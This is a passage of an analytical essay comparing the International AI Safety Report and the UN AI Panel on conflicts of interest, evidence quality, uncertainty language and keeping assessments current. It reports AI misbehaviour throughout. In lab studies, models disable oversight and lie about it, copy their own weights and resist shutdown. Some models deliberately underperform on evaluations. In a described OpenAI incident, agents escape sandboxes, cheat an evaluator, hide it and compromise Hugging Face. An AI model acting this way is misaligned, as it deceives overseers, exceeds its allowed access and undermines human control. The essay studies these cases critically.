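### What exclusion would cost

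The EU's rule would have kept at least four people off the UN Panel: Barral, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The first three are among the six members who, on a generous count, specialise in frontier AI or its safety. Excluding those three would have halved that group, unless the UN had found replacements outside the companies.

Excluding company employees from the Panel would be a serious loss because developers know things that outsiders don't, such as how a model behaves before release, which tests they abandoned and how their own staff use it. But an employee on the Panel may not be able to share much of this, since companies usually bind their staff to confidentiality. Such a member could mainly offer judgement, for example that a published test is easy to pass by accident. This is valuable, but an outside tester or a former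 employee could often provide it too.

The EU can exclude company staff partly because it has another way to get information. According to the European Commission, a member who leads a task can request information from a provider of a general-purpose model if a third of the panel (20 of the 60 experts) supports the request. Officials check that the request is necessary and proportionate before the Commission sends it to the company. Only the members working on the task see the answer, and they must first declare how they will use it and keep it confidential. Neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report has a comparable power in its founding terms.

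Even with this power, an expert has to know what to ask for, and an insider may be the only person who knows that a particular test took place. Former employees could help, but they may still own shares in the company, which they would have to disclose too.

Exclusion would also leave other interests in place. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that industry heavily funds AI research, so a professor whose laboratory depends on a developer's grant could still qualify under a rule based only on employers. If the rule also covered grants, the UN might struggle to fill its seats for frontier specialists. If it covered companies but not advocacy groups, the interests of those groups would remain.

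The benefit is harder to measure, because there is no public evidence that a company employee has changed a finding in the UN Panel's report. But suspicion alone can damage the report's credibility, especially when the Panel writes about concentrated corporate power. Governments that want to ignore a finding could point to the authors' employers, and because the declarations are unpublished, the Panel would have little evidence to answer them with.

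For a non-binding assessment, public declarations of interests and recusal from specific passages seem better than a general ban. The UN Panel could introduce both before its 2027 report, while a ban would mean removing members whom the General Assembly appointed until 2029. For the next term, the UN could keep developers' current employees out of the 40 seats and ask their companies to comment on drafts, as the Safety Report does. It should first make sure it can recruit enough frontier specialists from elsewhere.

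## Evidence, uncertainty and disagreement

Even experts with no conflict of interest have to rely on evidence that others produce. In AI, developers produce some of the most important evidence, and much of the rest is published before independent reviewers have checked it.

### What the reports accept as evidence

Between them, the two reports draw on five main kinds of source:

- peer-reviewed papers, which other researchers checked before a journal or conference accepted them;
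- preprints, which their authors posted online without waiting for that check;
- company documents, especially system cards, in which a developer describes a model and its own tests of it;
- results from outside evaluators, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute;
- news reports.

The January 2025 Safety Report accepted sources that had not been peer-reviewed but listed signs of quality, such as clear methods, openness about limitations and a fair discussion of objections. The introduction to the 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, gives no such list and mentions only a broad range of evidence published before December 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises "the best available evidence at the time of publication" but sets out no rules for choosing it.

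### A sample of the references

The table classifies the first 56 entries in each reference list by the form in which the list cites them. A paper cited from a preprint server counts as a preprint even if a journal published it later, except for the Safety Report, which counts as an institutional report. Works that the UN Panel lists twice count twice.

| Type of source | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
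|---|---|---|
| Journal articles and conference papers | 12 | 17 |
| Preprints and working papers | 26 | 15 |
| Company documents | 15 | 7 |
| Web pages of evaluators and AI research groups | 0 | 2 |
| Reports and databases from governments, institutes and other organisations | 2 | 12 |
| Books and book chapters | 1 | 1 |
| News and magazines | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 56 | 56 |

The sample makes the Safety Report seem more reliant on developers than it is. The report's first 40 entries support a table of example AI systems, for which a developer's description is the obvious source. The next 16 include seven peer-reviewed papers, six preprints and no company documents. The UN Panel's 56 entries cover only its introduction and first three findings, so they provide little evidence about its sources on health or human rights.

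A second count is fairer. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on a reference if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. Three of the 54 works cited in their subsection on the labour market have an asterisk, as do 14 of the 81 in the subsection on loss of control and 33 of the 56 in the sample. The writers seem to depend more on developers when the subject is closer to the models themselves.

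The asterisks that mark industry sources are useful but incomplete. None of the 12 peer-reviewed papers in the sample has one, although employees of Google and its sister companies wrote most of at least two of them. These are the AlphaFold 3 paper and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current models. The UN Panel does not mark industry sources.

### Why unreviewed evidence is hard to avoid

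Peer review is slow compared with AI development. METR posted its study of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete in March 2025. The UN Panel's reference list includes both that post and the peer-reviewed version, which it dates to 2026. Both reports rely on this measurement, and a rule allowing only peer-reviewed work would have delayed its use by most of a year.

A peer-reviewed result can also describe models that developers have since replaced. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a conference paper in which AI agents beat human researchers at engineering tasks of up to two hours but did less well at eight-hour tasks. The panel calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling" because systems have improved since then.

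Developers' own tests are hard to avoid for a different reason, which is that outsiders have limited access to models. Nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission. Even after release, outsiders can usually see only a closed model's outputs. The UN Panel describes a method that uses a classifier trained on a model's internal activity to check whether the model is being honest. Outside evaluators could use this method on closed models only if developers gave them deeper access than they do now.

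Besides sending their drafts to reviewers, assessors can check such evidence by comparing a developer's result with an outsider's. When Bengio and colleagues write that leading models are starting to recognise when someone is testing them, they cite two developers' system cards and three works without an asterisk. The system cards are fairly credible on this point because a developer that reports this finding is admitting that its other test results may be unreliable.

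Evaluators can also keep their test questions private, so that a model cannot have memorised the answers during training.

None of these checks reveals a test that a company ran and never published. Comparing sources helps less when they share a weakness. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when given information that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. If a model does this in a real evaluation, the developer and the outside evaluator could both underestimate its capabilities, and their agreement would wrongly appear to confirm the result.

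### How a wrong date survived review at the IPCC

In 2007 the IPCC's volume on the impacts of climate change stated that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high". It cited a report by the environmental charity WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist* that relied on a glaciologist's remarks. No peer-reviewed study supported the date.

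The next sentence should have made readers suspicious, because in it the authors forecast that the glaciers would still cover 100,000 square kilometres in 2035. One expert reviewer pointed the authors to research on growing glaciers in the Karakoram range, and the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. The authors kept the date anyway. Governments never had to approve it line by line, because it was in a chapter and not in the summary for policymakers. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010.

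The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of science academies that later became part of the InterAcademy Partnership, to examine the IPCC's procedures. In *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), the council found that IPCC authors had not considered reviewers' comments carefully enough and that the editors overseeing the review had not made them do so. It also found that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them.

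The council wanted stricter rules for judging unreviewed sources and clear labels on them, but it did not propose banning them. It noted that peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in the physical science volume of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, but only 36% in the volume on limiting climate change. The UN Panel's share, 17 out of 56, or 30%, is not far below that 36%.

The IPCC tightened its procedures in 2011. Authors must assess the quality of any unreviewed source they use. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and blogs and social media are never acceptable. The IPCC also adopted a procedure for correcting errors after publication.

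Rules like these, or one careful outside reader, might have caught several claims in the UN Panel's preliminary report:

- The executive summary credits automated laboratories with a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery. In the body of the report, the tenfold increase is in the amount of data they produce.
- The summary describes over 60% of jobs in 2018 as new compared with 1945. In the body, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940 and the claim covers only the United States.
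- The Panel writes that "AI developers" reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. The only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive.
- The Panel gives a forecast of 1.2% a year for AI's contribution to US productivity growth. A footnote describes the same 1.2% as total productivity growth, which would include growth that has nothing to do with AI.
- An unnamed AI health assistant achieved 93% accuracy in sorting patients, against 85% for a "comparable foreign solution". The source is a trade magazine's news item about a product of Sber Health, part of the Sberbank group.

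The last claim most resembles the glacier date, because the Panel presents a news item about a company's product as a scientific result and doesn't name the company. Nothing suggests that Andrei Neznamov, the Panel member from Sberbank, proposed the citation, but if industry sources had been labeled, the other members would have known to look for an independent test.

None of these slips is as serious as the glacier error, and some of the claims may turn out to be true. But the first two claims are stated more strongly in the summary than in the body, and the summary is the part most ministers will read.

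### Fixed words for likelihood

Calibrated language gives words for likelihood and confidence a fixed meaning throughout a report. The IPCC's authors use this scale for likelihood:

| Term | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
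| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so calling something "likely" does not rule out that it is almost certain. A separate scale expresses confidence in a finding, from very low to very high. Authors choose the level by judging how much good evidence there is (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high). An author who had to rate the evidence for the 2035 date would have had to call it limited, and might then have looked for a better source.

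Neither AI report has a scale that assigns probabilities to words such as "likely". Bengio and colleagues write that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, that adoption is "likely" below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and that a shortage of energy will "likely" not stop the growth of computing power this decade. The second statement is an estimate of something researchers could measure today, while the other two are predictions. Readers cannot tell whether "likely" means 70% or 95% in any of the three.

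The UN Panel is even less precise. It warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A minister could reasonably take "may" to mean anything from a one-in-a-thousand chance to an even chance.

The two reports also differ in how they describe a survey of 666 people about their use of AI tools and their critical thinking. Bengio and colleagues report that heavier users scored lower on a self-assessment scale, and add that research on the subject is at an early stage. The Panel cites the survey to support its statement that relying on AI in place of mental effort "can undermine critical thinking". The survey found an association, which may exist because people who think less critically use AI more. Readers can judge from the Safety Report's wording how much to conclude from the study, even without a formal scale.

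Both AI reports could adopt the terms of the confidence scale now, because authors can write "limited evidence, low agreement" without calculating anything. They could use the likelihood scale only where they have data or a proper forecast. Critics of calibrated language can argue that numbers would make guesses about new risks look like measurements. This is a good argument against giving a percentage for, say, an AI-assisted pandemic, but it does not apply to the confidence scale.

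### Scenarios and forecasts

For the 2026 edition, Bengio's team worked with the OECD on scenarios for AI in 2030 and with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. A scenario describes a possible future, with or without an estimate of its probability, while a forecast includes a numerical probability.

The OECD developed four scenarios:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
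|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can do structured work on a computer | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on chips |
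| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks, like a human remote worker | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

Each scenario comes with an explanation of how it could happen. For example, progress could stall if investment fell sharply or larger training runs brought smaller gains, and it could accelerate if AI systems contributed more to developing their successors. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible. Bengio and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios, so a minister can test a policy against each one but cannot tell which to prepare for first.

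The UN Panel considers a narrower range of trajectories. It describes the field as moving towards networks of agents and, "ultimately, self-improving systems". It mentions shortages of energy and data but does not list a stall in progress among the possible trajectories. The Safety Report had treated a stall as plausible five months earlier, and the Panel does not explain why it left this out.

Unlike scenarios, forecasts show how far experts disagree. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who have good records of predicting events in many fields. Conditional on AI systems outperforming human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%. Bengio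 and colleagues don't specify which group gave this estimate, but it was presumably the superforecasters, since the experts' estimate was already 20%.

In the IPCC's terms, the AI specialists considered this acceleration unlikely and the superforecasters considered it very unlikely. This is more informative than saying, as Bengio and colleagues do when they introduce the subject, that experts disagree about whether AI could dramatically speed up its own development.

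The median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. Researchers will eventually be able to check this figure, and if the true one is 3% or 15%, readers will have a reason to trust similar forecasts less. A statement that AI "may" need much more electricity can't be checked in the same way. But a median can hide a wide range of answers, and a pilot study is weak support for any important decision.

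### Four kinds of agreement

When experts present a finding together, the amount of agreement behind it may be any of the following:

- unanimity, when every member accepts every statement;
- broad consensus, when nearly all members accept the report as a whole, even if they object to parts of it;
- a majority view, when more than half support a particular statement;
- a chair's synthesis, when one person decides how to describe what the experts think.

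The UN Panel claims broad consensus but does not require members to "endorse every single point". A panel of 40 needs some such allowance to publish anything of substance, but readers can learn little from it about the support for any one finding. Suppose the report contained 200 findings and each member rejected five. If no two members rejected the same finding, every finding would have 39 supporters. If 15 members all rejected the same finding about loss of control, it would have at most 25. The Panel could describe both situations in the same words, and all 40 members could sign the report in either case.

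The Panel could solve this by publishing the level of support for its main findings without naming members. Forty members could rate 20 findings in an afternoon.

The Safety Report is a chair's synthesis, and Bengio's team deals with disagreement by describing it in the text. The writers acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points", but they mostly describe disagreements in the published research. They report that economists disagree about jobs, for example, but don't say whether they disagree about this themselves. This is probably the right choice for a synthesis of research, since readers need to know the state of the field more than the opinions of 33 people.

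This method is most useful when it also explains why experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues trace much of the argument about jobs to whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether it will create new kinds of work. Governments can watch for evidence on both questions to judge which economists are right.

The UN Panel treats economics in a similar way. It presents a forecast that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years alongside one of 5–7% higher economic output over the same period, and adds a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also notes that most of the disagreement in one large survey was about how labour markets would absorb AI rather than how fast AI would advance. This passage fulfils the Panel's stated mandate of documenting "scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements".

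### A dissent in the interim report

Formal dissents are rare in both bodies, and the UN Panel's preliminary report has none.

The May 2024 interim report includes a dissent from a member of the Expert Advisory Panel. The member worried that the report's language might make humanity's outlook seem bleak no matter what people did, and that this could make the report less influential with policymakers.

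The objection is about tone, not a particular finding, so it does not help readers judge the evidence. It is still reasonable, because a minister who believes that nothing will work has no reason to act. Bengio was also able to record it in a few lines without changing the rest of the text. A dissent that explained what was wrong with a specific claim would have been more useful.

### Loss of control in three reports

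Loss of control is a good test of how the two bodies handle uncertainty, because the evidence is thin, the possible harm is extreme and Bengio's name is on all three texts compared here.

| | Safety Report, January 2025 | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Hypothetical future scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | Scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | None |
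| Current systems | Broad consensus that they lack the necessary capabilities | Lack the necessary capabilities, but are improving in relevant areas | No statement on their capabilities, but oversight is already inadequate |
| Likelihood | Experts' views range from implausible to likely | Uncertain, and experts disagree | Grows significantly as systems gain autonomy |
| Severity | Up to human extinction, according to some experts | Potentially extreme, with extinction plausible according to some experts | Part of a general warning about catastrophic outcomes |

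The two Safety Reports are similar in substance. The 2025 report lists two conditions for loss of control: AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, and they would have to use them. The 2026 report adds a third, that people deploy such systems where the systems have the access and opportunity to do harm. This makes the analysis more useful to governments, which can restrict an AI system's access to a power grid more easily than they can change how it behaves.

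The 2026 report describes the disagreement less completely, however. The 2025 report distinguished experts who considered loss of control implausible, those who considered it likely, and those who thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues contrast people who find outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible (citing six works) with people who find them implausible (citing four). This account has no clear place for experts in the middle, who may well be numerous.

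The later edition describes the limits of experiments better. In one laboratory study, models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues explain that the researchers had told the models to achieve their goal "at all costs". In the same study, a model copied what appeared to be its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how it works) to a new server. However, current models could not reliably complete other key steps of self-replication. These details help readers judge how closely the experiments resemble real use. The evidence dates from before December 2025, and later findings could change the conclusion about current systems.

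The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives few details about the experiments on shutdown avoidance. In its executive summary, the panel says that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, but it doesn't mention what the researchers had told the systems to do. In the body of the report, it cites a 2024 survey of research on AI deception for a similar statement, so readers have to search the survey for the details. The main paragraph on loss of control has no references.

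The Panel also does not mention that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Its list of subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions" includes biological weapons, labour markets and supply chains, but not loss of control. Readers who saw only this report might conclude that the science is more settled on loss of control than on labour markets.

The Panel may have had good reasons for its stronger wording. It was writing about half a year after the Safety Report's cut-off for evidence, and it correctly noted that no reliable methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems. Someone can be sure of that and still be unsure how likely a loss of control is. But since the main paragraph cites nothing, readers cannot tell whether new evidence or the members' own judgement led to the change.

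In the IPCC's terms, the 2026 Safety Report might be said to show medium evidence and high agreement that models can deceive people in laboratory tests, but limited evidence and low agreement on whether this will lead to a loss of control. Another reader might choose different levels. The Panel could have added ratings like these without weakening its warning about oversight.

### The remarks of 21 September 2026

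The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports what three Panel members said about this kind of risk at an event in New York, held alongside the UN General Assembly. A journalist had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI who had claimed earlier that month that the people who develop AI think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. An engineer who left Google DeepMind in July had made similar comments.

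Joëlle Barral said that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa complained that people describe AI risk either as the end of everything or as nothing to worry about, and said the truth is more nuanced. Yoshua Bengio said that shouting invites others to shout back. He distinguished between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

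In the remarks that The Straits Times quotes, nobody said extinction was impossible or even improbable, though the headline could give the impression that the Panel had dismissed the danger. Bengio called for a rational discussion that would include "the severity of the risks". The three were speaking for themselves, not presenting a finding that the Panel had agreed.

Each speaker's position is also relevant. Barral works for Google DeepMind, and developers benefit from a calmer debate about their products, but her point about separating knowledge from ignorance is still correct. Ressa had herself spoken of an "information Armageddon" in June.

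Bengio's distinction is the most useful of the three contributions. Coxon's statement is mainly evidence of what some developers believe. Their opinion deserves attention because they know the systems well, but it does not measure the risk. Bengio's distinction would also improve the Panel's text on loss of control, which moves from laboratory results to the dangers of future systems without marking which claims are extrapolations from the evidence.

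## Keeping an assessment current

Even a carefully worded finding describes the evidence at one moment, and people read it later. Three delays widen the gap between events and what readers know about them. First, researchers need time to turn an event into evidence that others can use. The writers then stop adding evidence some time before they publish. Finally, readers depend on the published text until a new edition replaces it.

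| Delay | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From event to usable evidence | Days for a test score, months for a company incident, a year or more for effects on society | The same, since both bodies draw on the same research |
| From evidence cut-off to publication | About two months | No cut-off date given, but at most about four months from the first meeting |
| From publication to the next full edition | About a year, if the team keeps to its past rhythm | About ten months |

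### Where the time goes

The first delay varies most. In July 2025, several AI systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and assessors could use that result almost at once. Statistics take longer. The UN Panel reported that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 elsewhere, according to *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* in The Indian Express. Those figures were at least six months old when the Panel published them, but the delay probably did little harm, because the balance between countries changes more slowly than the abilities of the best models.

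Incidents inside companies are the hardest for an assessment to keep up with. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late May 2026, OpenAI noticed that models in one of its evaluations were escaping their sandbox, a closed test environment, and let the evaluation continue. The UN Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, but outsiders could not read OpenAI's account of those early signs until 26 August, about three months after the event. Writing faster would not have helped the panel cover the incident, because the evidence was in OpenAI's logs.

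Assessors have more control over the second delay. The 2026 Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February, about nine weeks later. The UN Panel published 120 days after its first meeting. Its members promised the best evidence available at the time of publication but did not specify a cut-off date. A paragraph drafted in April and not updated would have been over two months old by July, while another might include a study from June. Readers could allow for this if the Panel printed a cut-off date for each chapter.

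The third delay is the longest for both bodies, and it does the most damage when the subject is changing quickly.

### Half an hour in February, three hours in May

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In May, METR estimated that the best system it had measured had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, meaning that it completes tasks that take a human that long four times in five. The February figure seems to have become about six times too low in three months.

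Some of that gap was predictable. The UN Panel gave a range of four to seven months for the doubling time of AI task length. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. In a year, it grows by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four months and about 3.3 if it doubles every seven. The table applies both rates to a horizon of 30 minutes at the start of December 2025.

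| Date | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, evidence cut-off | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| February 2026, publication | 37 minutes | 42 minutes |
| May 2026, METR's new figure | 49 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| February 2027, a possible next edition | 2 hours | 5 hours 39 minutes |

The number was therefore probably too low when it was published, though not by enough to mislead anyone. By a third edition, it could be wrong by a factor of four to eleven.

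METR's May figure is well above both columns. Taken at face value, it implies a doubling about every two months, but the two measurements are not strictly comparable. METR gives a system many tasks of different lengths, records which ones it completes, and fits a curve relating success to the time people need, to find the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. The result depends on the tasks, especially the long ones, which are few and expensive to create.

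In January 2026, after the Safety Report's evidence cutoff, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a new set of tasks that included more long ones. GPT-5 was probably the system behind the 50% horizon of "over 2 hours" that Bengio's team reported in October 2025. On the new tasks, METR measured the same model's 50% horizon at about three and a half hours. In March, METR also corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

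A change of this size could explain part of the sixfold rise, but not most of it. Rounding may explain a little more, since "about half an hour" is imprecise. The safest comparison uses only results from the new set, on which METR has remeasured older models, because comparing the February and May figures directly will exaggerate the speed of progress. Ignoring the May figure, however, will understate what AI agents can do.

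A change in the success rate used to measure AI agents can also mislead readers. In October 2025, Bengio's team reported that agents could complete tasks of over two hours half the time. In February 2026, it reported that they could reliably complete tasks of about half an hour. Someone who missed the change in success rate might conclude that agents had become worse.

### The Key Updates of 2025

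Bengio's team had already accepted that yearly reports were too slow. In his October 2025 foreword to the first Key Update, Bengio wrote that significant changes can occur within months, "sometimes weeks".

The first one dealt with capabilities and what they meant for several risks. It gave readers of the January 2025 edition new figures:

- The 50% time horizon of leading systems had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in about a year.
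- The best models solved over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering tasks, up from about 40% in late 2024.
- They answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, where models from early 2024 had managed less than 5%.

It also changed the explanation for progress, which was probably more useful than any of the scores. Developers had previously improved their models mainly by making them larger, but many of the biggest gains now came from additional training after the main stage and from letting models use more computing power while they worked on an answer. A reader who tracked only model size would have missed much of this progress.

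On risks, the writers covered developers' precautions against the use of new models to make weapons, and a few studies in which models misled their evaluators. They also reported that many people now used AI at work, but that overall employment and wages had barely changed. Reporting that little has changed is helpful because readers otherwise can't tell whether nothing happened or nobody looked.

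The second Key Update followed in November 2025 and covered technical safeguards and risk management. Together, the two updates served as preparation for much of the full edition, which has one chapter each on capabilities, risks and risk management. The Olympiad result appeared in the first Key Update after about three months and in the full edition after more than six.

The timing of the updates could have been better. Readers waited at least eight months after the January 2025 edition for an update, then received three publications in about four months. An update in June or July would have replaced figures that were already six months old, whereas by November the next full edition was only about ten weeks away. The new writing team was still planning until July, which may be why nothing came out earlier.

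### Rolling updates at the UN

The United Nations described its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as "designed to move with the technology". The Panel planned for updates from the start, saying its preliminary report would be "updated progressively throughout the year", with thematic briefs on developments as they arise.

Progressive updating could mean revising the report itself, or leaving it unchanged and publishing new texts alongside it. So far the Panel seems to have chosen the second. This is easier for the writers, but someone who reads only the preliminary report will not learn that the Panel has since said more about, for instance, loss of control. A note beside each affected passage, linking to the relevant brief, would solve this with little effort.

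The first brief came out 82 days after the preliminary report, and the second came out 62 days later. Both gaps were shorter than the one between the January 2025 Safety Report and its first Key Update.

### The brief of 21 September 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, about an incident at OpenAI, on the web page *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the page, between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

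OpenAI released two technical reports on the incident in late August. On 1 September, Kahn (2026) called them "the big news of the past week" in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. The Panel published its brief 26 days after the reports, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It labelled the brief an "advance unedited version", a term the UN uses for documents it releases before it has finished editing them.

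The Panel's main finding concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with what people intended. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the reasoning at length. An ordinary system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the question, and a more competent system will make fewer such mistakes. But a misaligned system's actions work together toward the wrong goal, so greater competence can make it better at reaching that goal and concealing what it does.

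The Panel considers the incident a documented example of misalignment. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to cheat, and leaving the test environment was a step towards cheating successfully. The Panel also found that several layers of protection had failed at once, including network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the response.

The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. METR's investigation was the most independent of these sources, but it was narrow. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, OpenAI had engaged METR and Redwood Research to assess the agents' behaviour, and METR made clear that its review would be brief and answer specific questions. The review was not a full investigation of root causes. The Panel's account of what the agents did is therefore better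 supported than any account of why they did it.

The members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. They also declined to treat the end of the incident as proof that people will keep control of more capable agents. The evidence supports both positions, because one incident can show that something is possible but not how often it will occur.

The September brief is in some respects better than the July preliminary report, despite its shorter deadline. The members defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. They also acknowledged that some experts consider outcomes such as human extinction plausible while others think them highly unlikely. The July report did not include a definition or mention that experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control. In the brief, the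 members also separated what the incident showed from what might happen with future systems. Having a single subject probably made this easier, because in July the same members had covered seven domains and given loss of control little space.

The publicity was less careful than this. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported this as a warning that current "firewalls" were unravelling, which is a much narrower claim. Bengio said in the release that the conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This is only partly right, because the agents were being trained and tested when they reached the outside systems.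 Everyday users do not usually score agents on a cybersecurity test, so the incident is weaker evidence about ordinary use than his phrase suggests.

### Two weeks later, an objection to the framing

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued on 6 October, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, that the Panel had chosen the wrong case and misdescribed it. In their view, the agents did what their developers had built them to do. A developer that sets a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules should expect harmful shortcuts. They say that treating the incident as a new kind of AI failure moves the blame from the company to the model.

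Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's language. The Panel's members explained that words such as "goal", "seek" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind, but elsewhere they wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that the messages agents exchange only reflect what is plausible given the agents' training data and input text.

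The complaint about blame is partly fair, since the title and most of the argument are about the agents. But the Panel did not ignore the company. When explaining its terms, it mentions "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment, and in its press release it gives neglected cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. The two explanations are also compatible. OpenAI may have been careless, and its training may also have produced agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, a problem that even a careful company would want to know about.

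The complaint about language is stronger, and the problem was easy to fix. Replacing "willingly took the risk" with "took actions that could lose them the reward" would have described the same behaviour without making a claim about motives. It is harder to tell whether the agents' messages show anything like an intention, and the critics are more certain about this than the evidence allows.

### A slower subject in November

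The second brief, on capacity-building, was not a response to an incident. The Panel released it on 22 November 2026, the day before a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The members found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. Countries can use existing systems, run or adapt models that anyone can download, or build their own, including small systems for a single task. In each case, the results depend on the country's data, computing power, skills and institutions. The Panel considers data the most reusable of these investments and says it receives the least money.

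UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, adds that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. A system that passed its tests in English may therefore be less safe in other languages. The members suggest that countries can check this with test questions developed with native speakers.

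Little of this material depends on what happened in the previous month. A finding about the need for local data will probably still be correct in a year, even if every model mentioned beside it is obsolete. Waiting for a full round of outside review would have done readers little harm, and the Panel could have used the time to ask people who run such projects whether its examples had worked as described.

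The second brief's subject also shows that thematic briefs need not follow the news, though two briefs are too few to establish a pattern. Poor performance in a minority language attracts less attention than an attack by AI agents. If the Panel had published only about incidents, its output would have drifted towards whatever journalists were covering.

### The price of speed

The shorter formats come with less visible review. The table counts only the people and organisations that each body names.

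| | Safety Report, February 2026 | First Key Update, October 2025 | UN brief, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 33 | 18 | The Panel's 40 members as a group |
| Outside reviewers | 71 people and 48 organisations | 5 people | None in the announcement |
| Subject | Capabilities, eight kinds of risk, and risk management | Capabilities and their effect on several risks | One incident |

The first Key Update had more review than the second row shows. Governments' nominees gave technical feedback, and its contributors include 23 Senior Advisers. Bengio's team could keep these groups on hand between editions and ask them to read a short document. But the update relied on a small circle that already knew the project. It lists no company or civil society reviewers, and all five people it thanks for comments and other support were also informal reviewers of the 2026 edition.

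Much of the outside review of the September brief seems to have started after publication. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the text and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it further, dpa-AFX reports. The Panel plans to post revised versions at the same address and list the earlier ones below. Once there is a second version, readers can compare it with the first and see what the members changed, which neither body's main report allows. A short list of the changes, with reasons, would save readers from having to make the comparison themselves.

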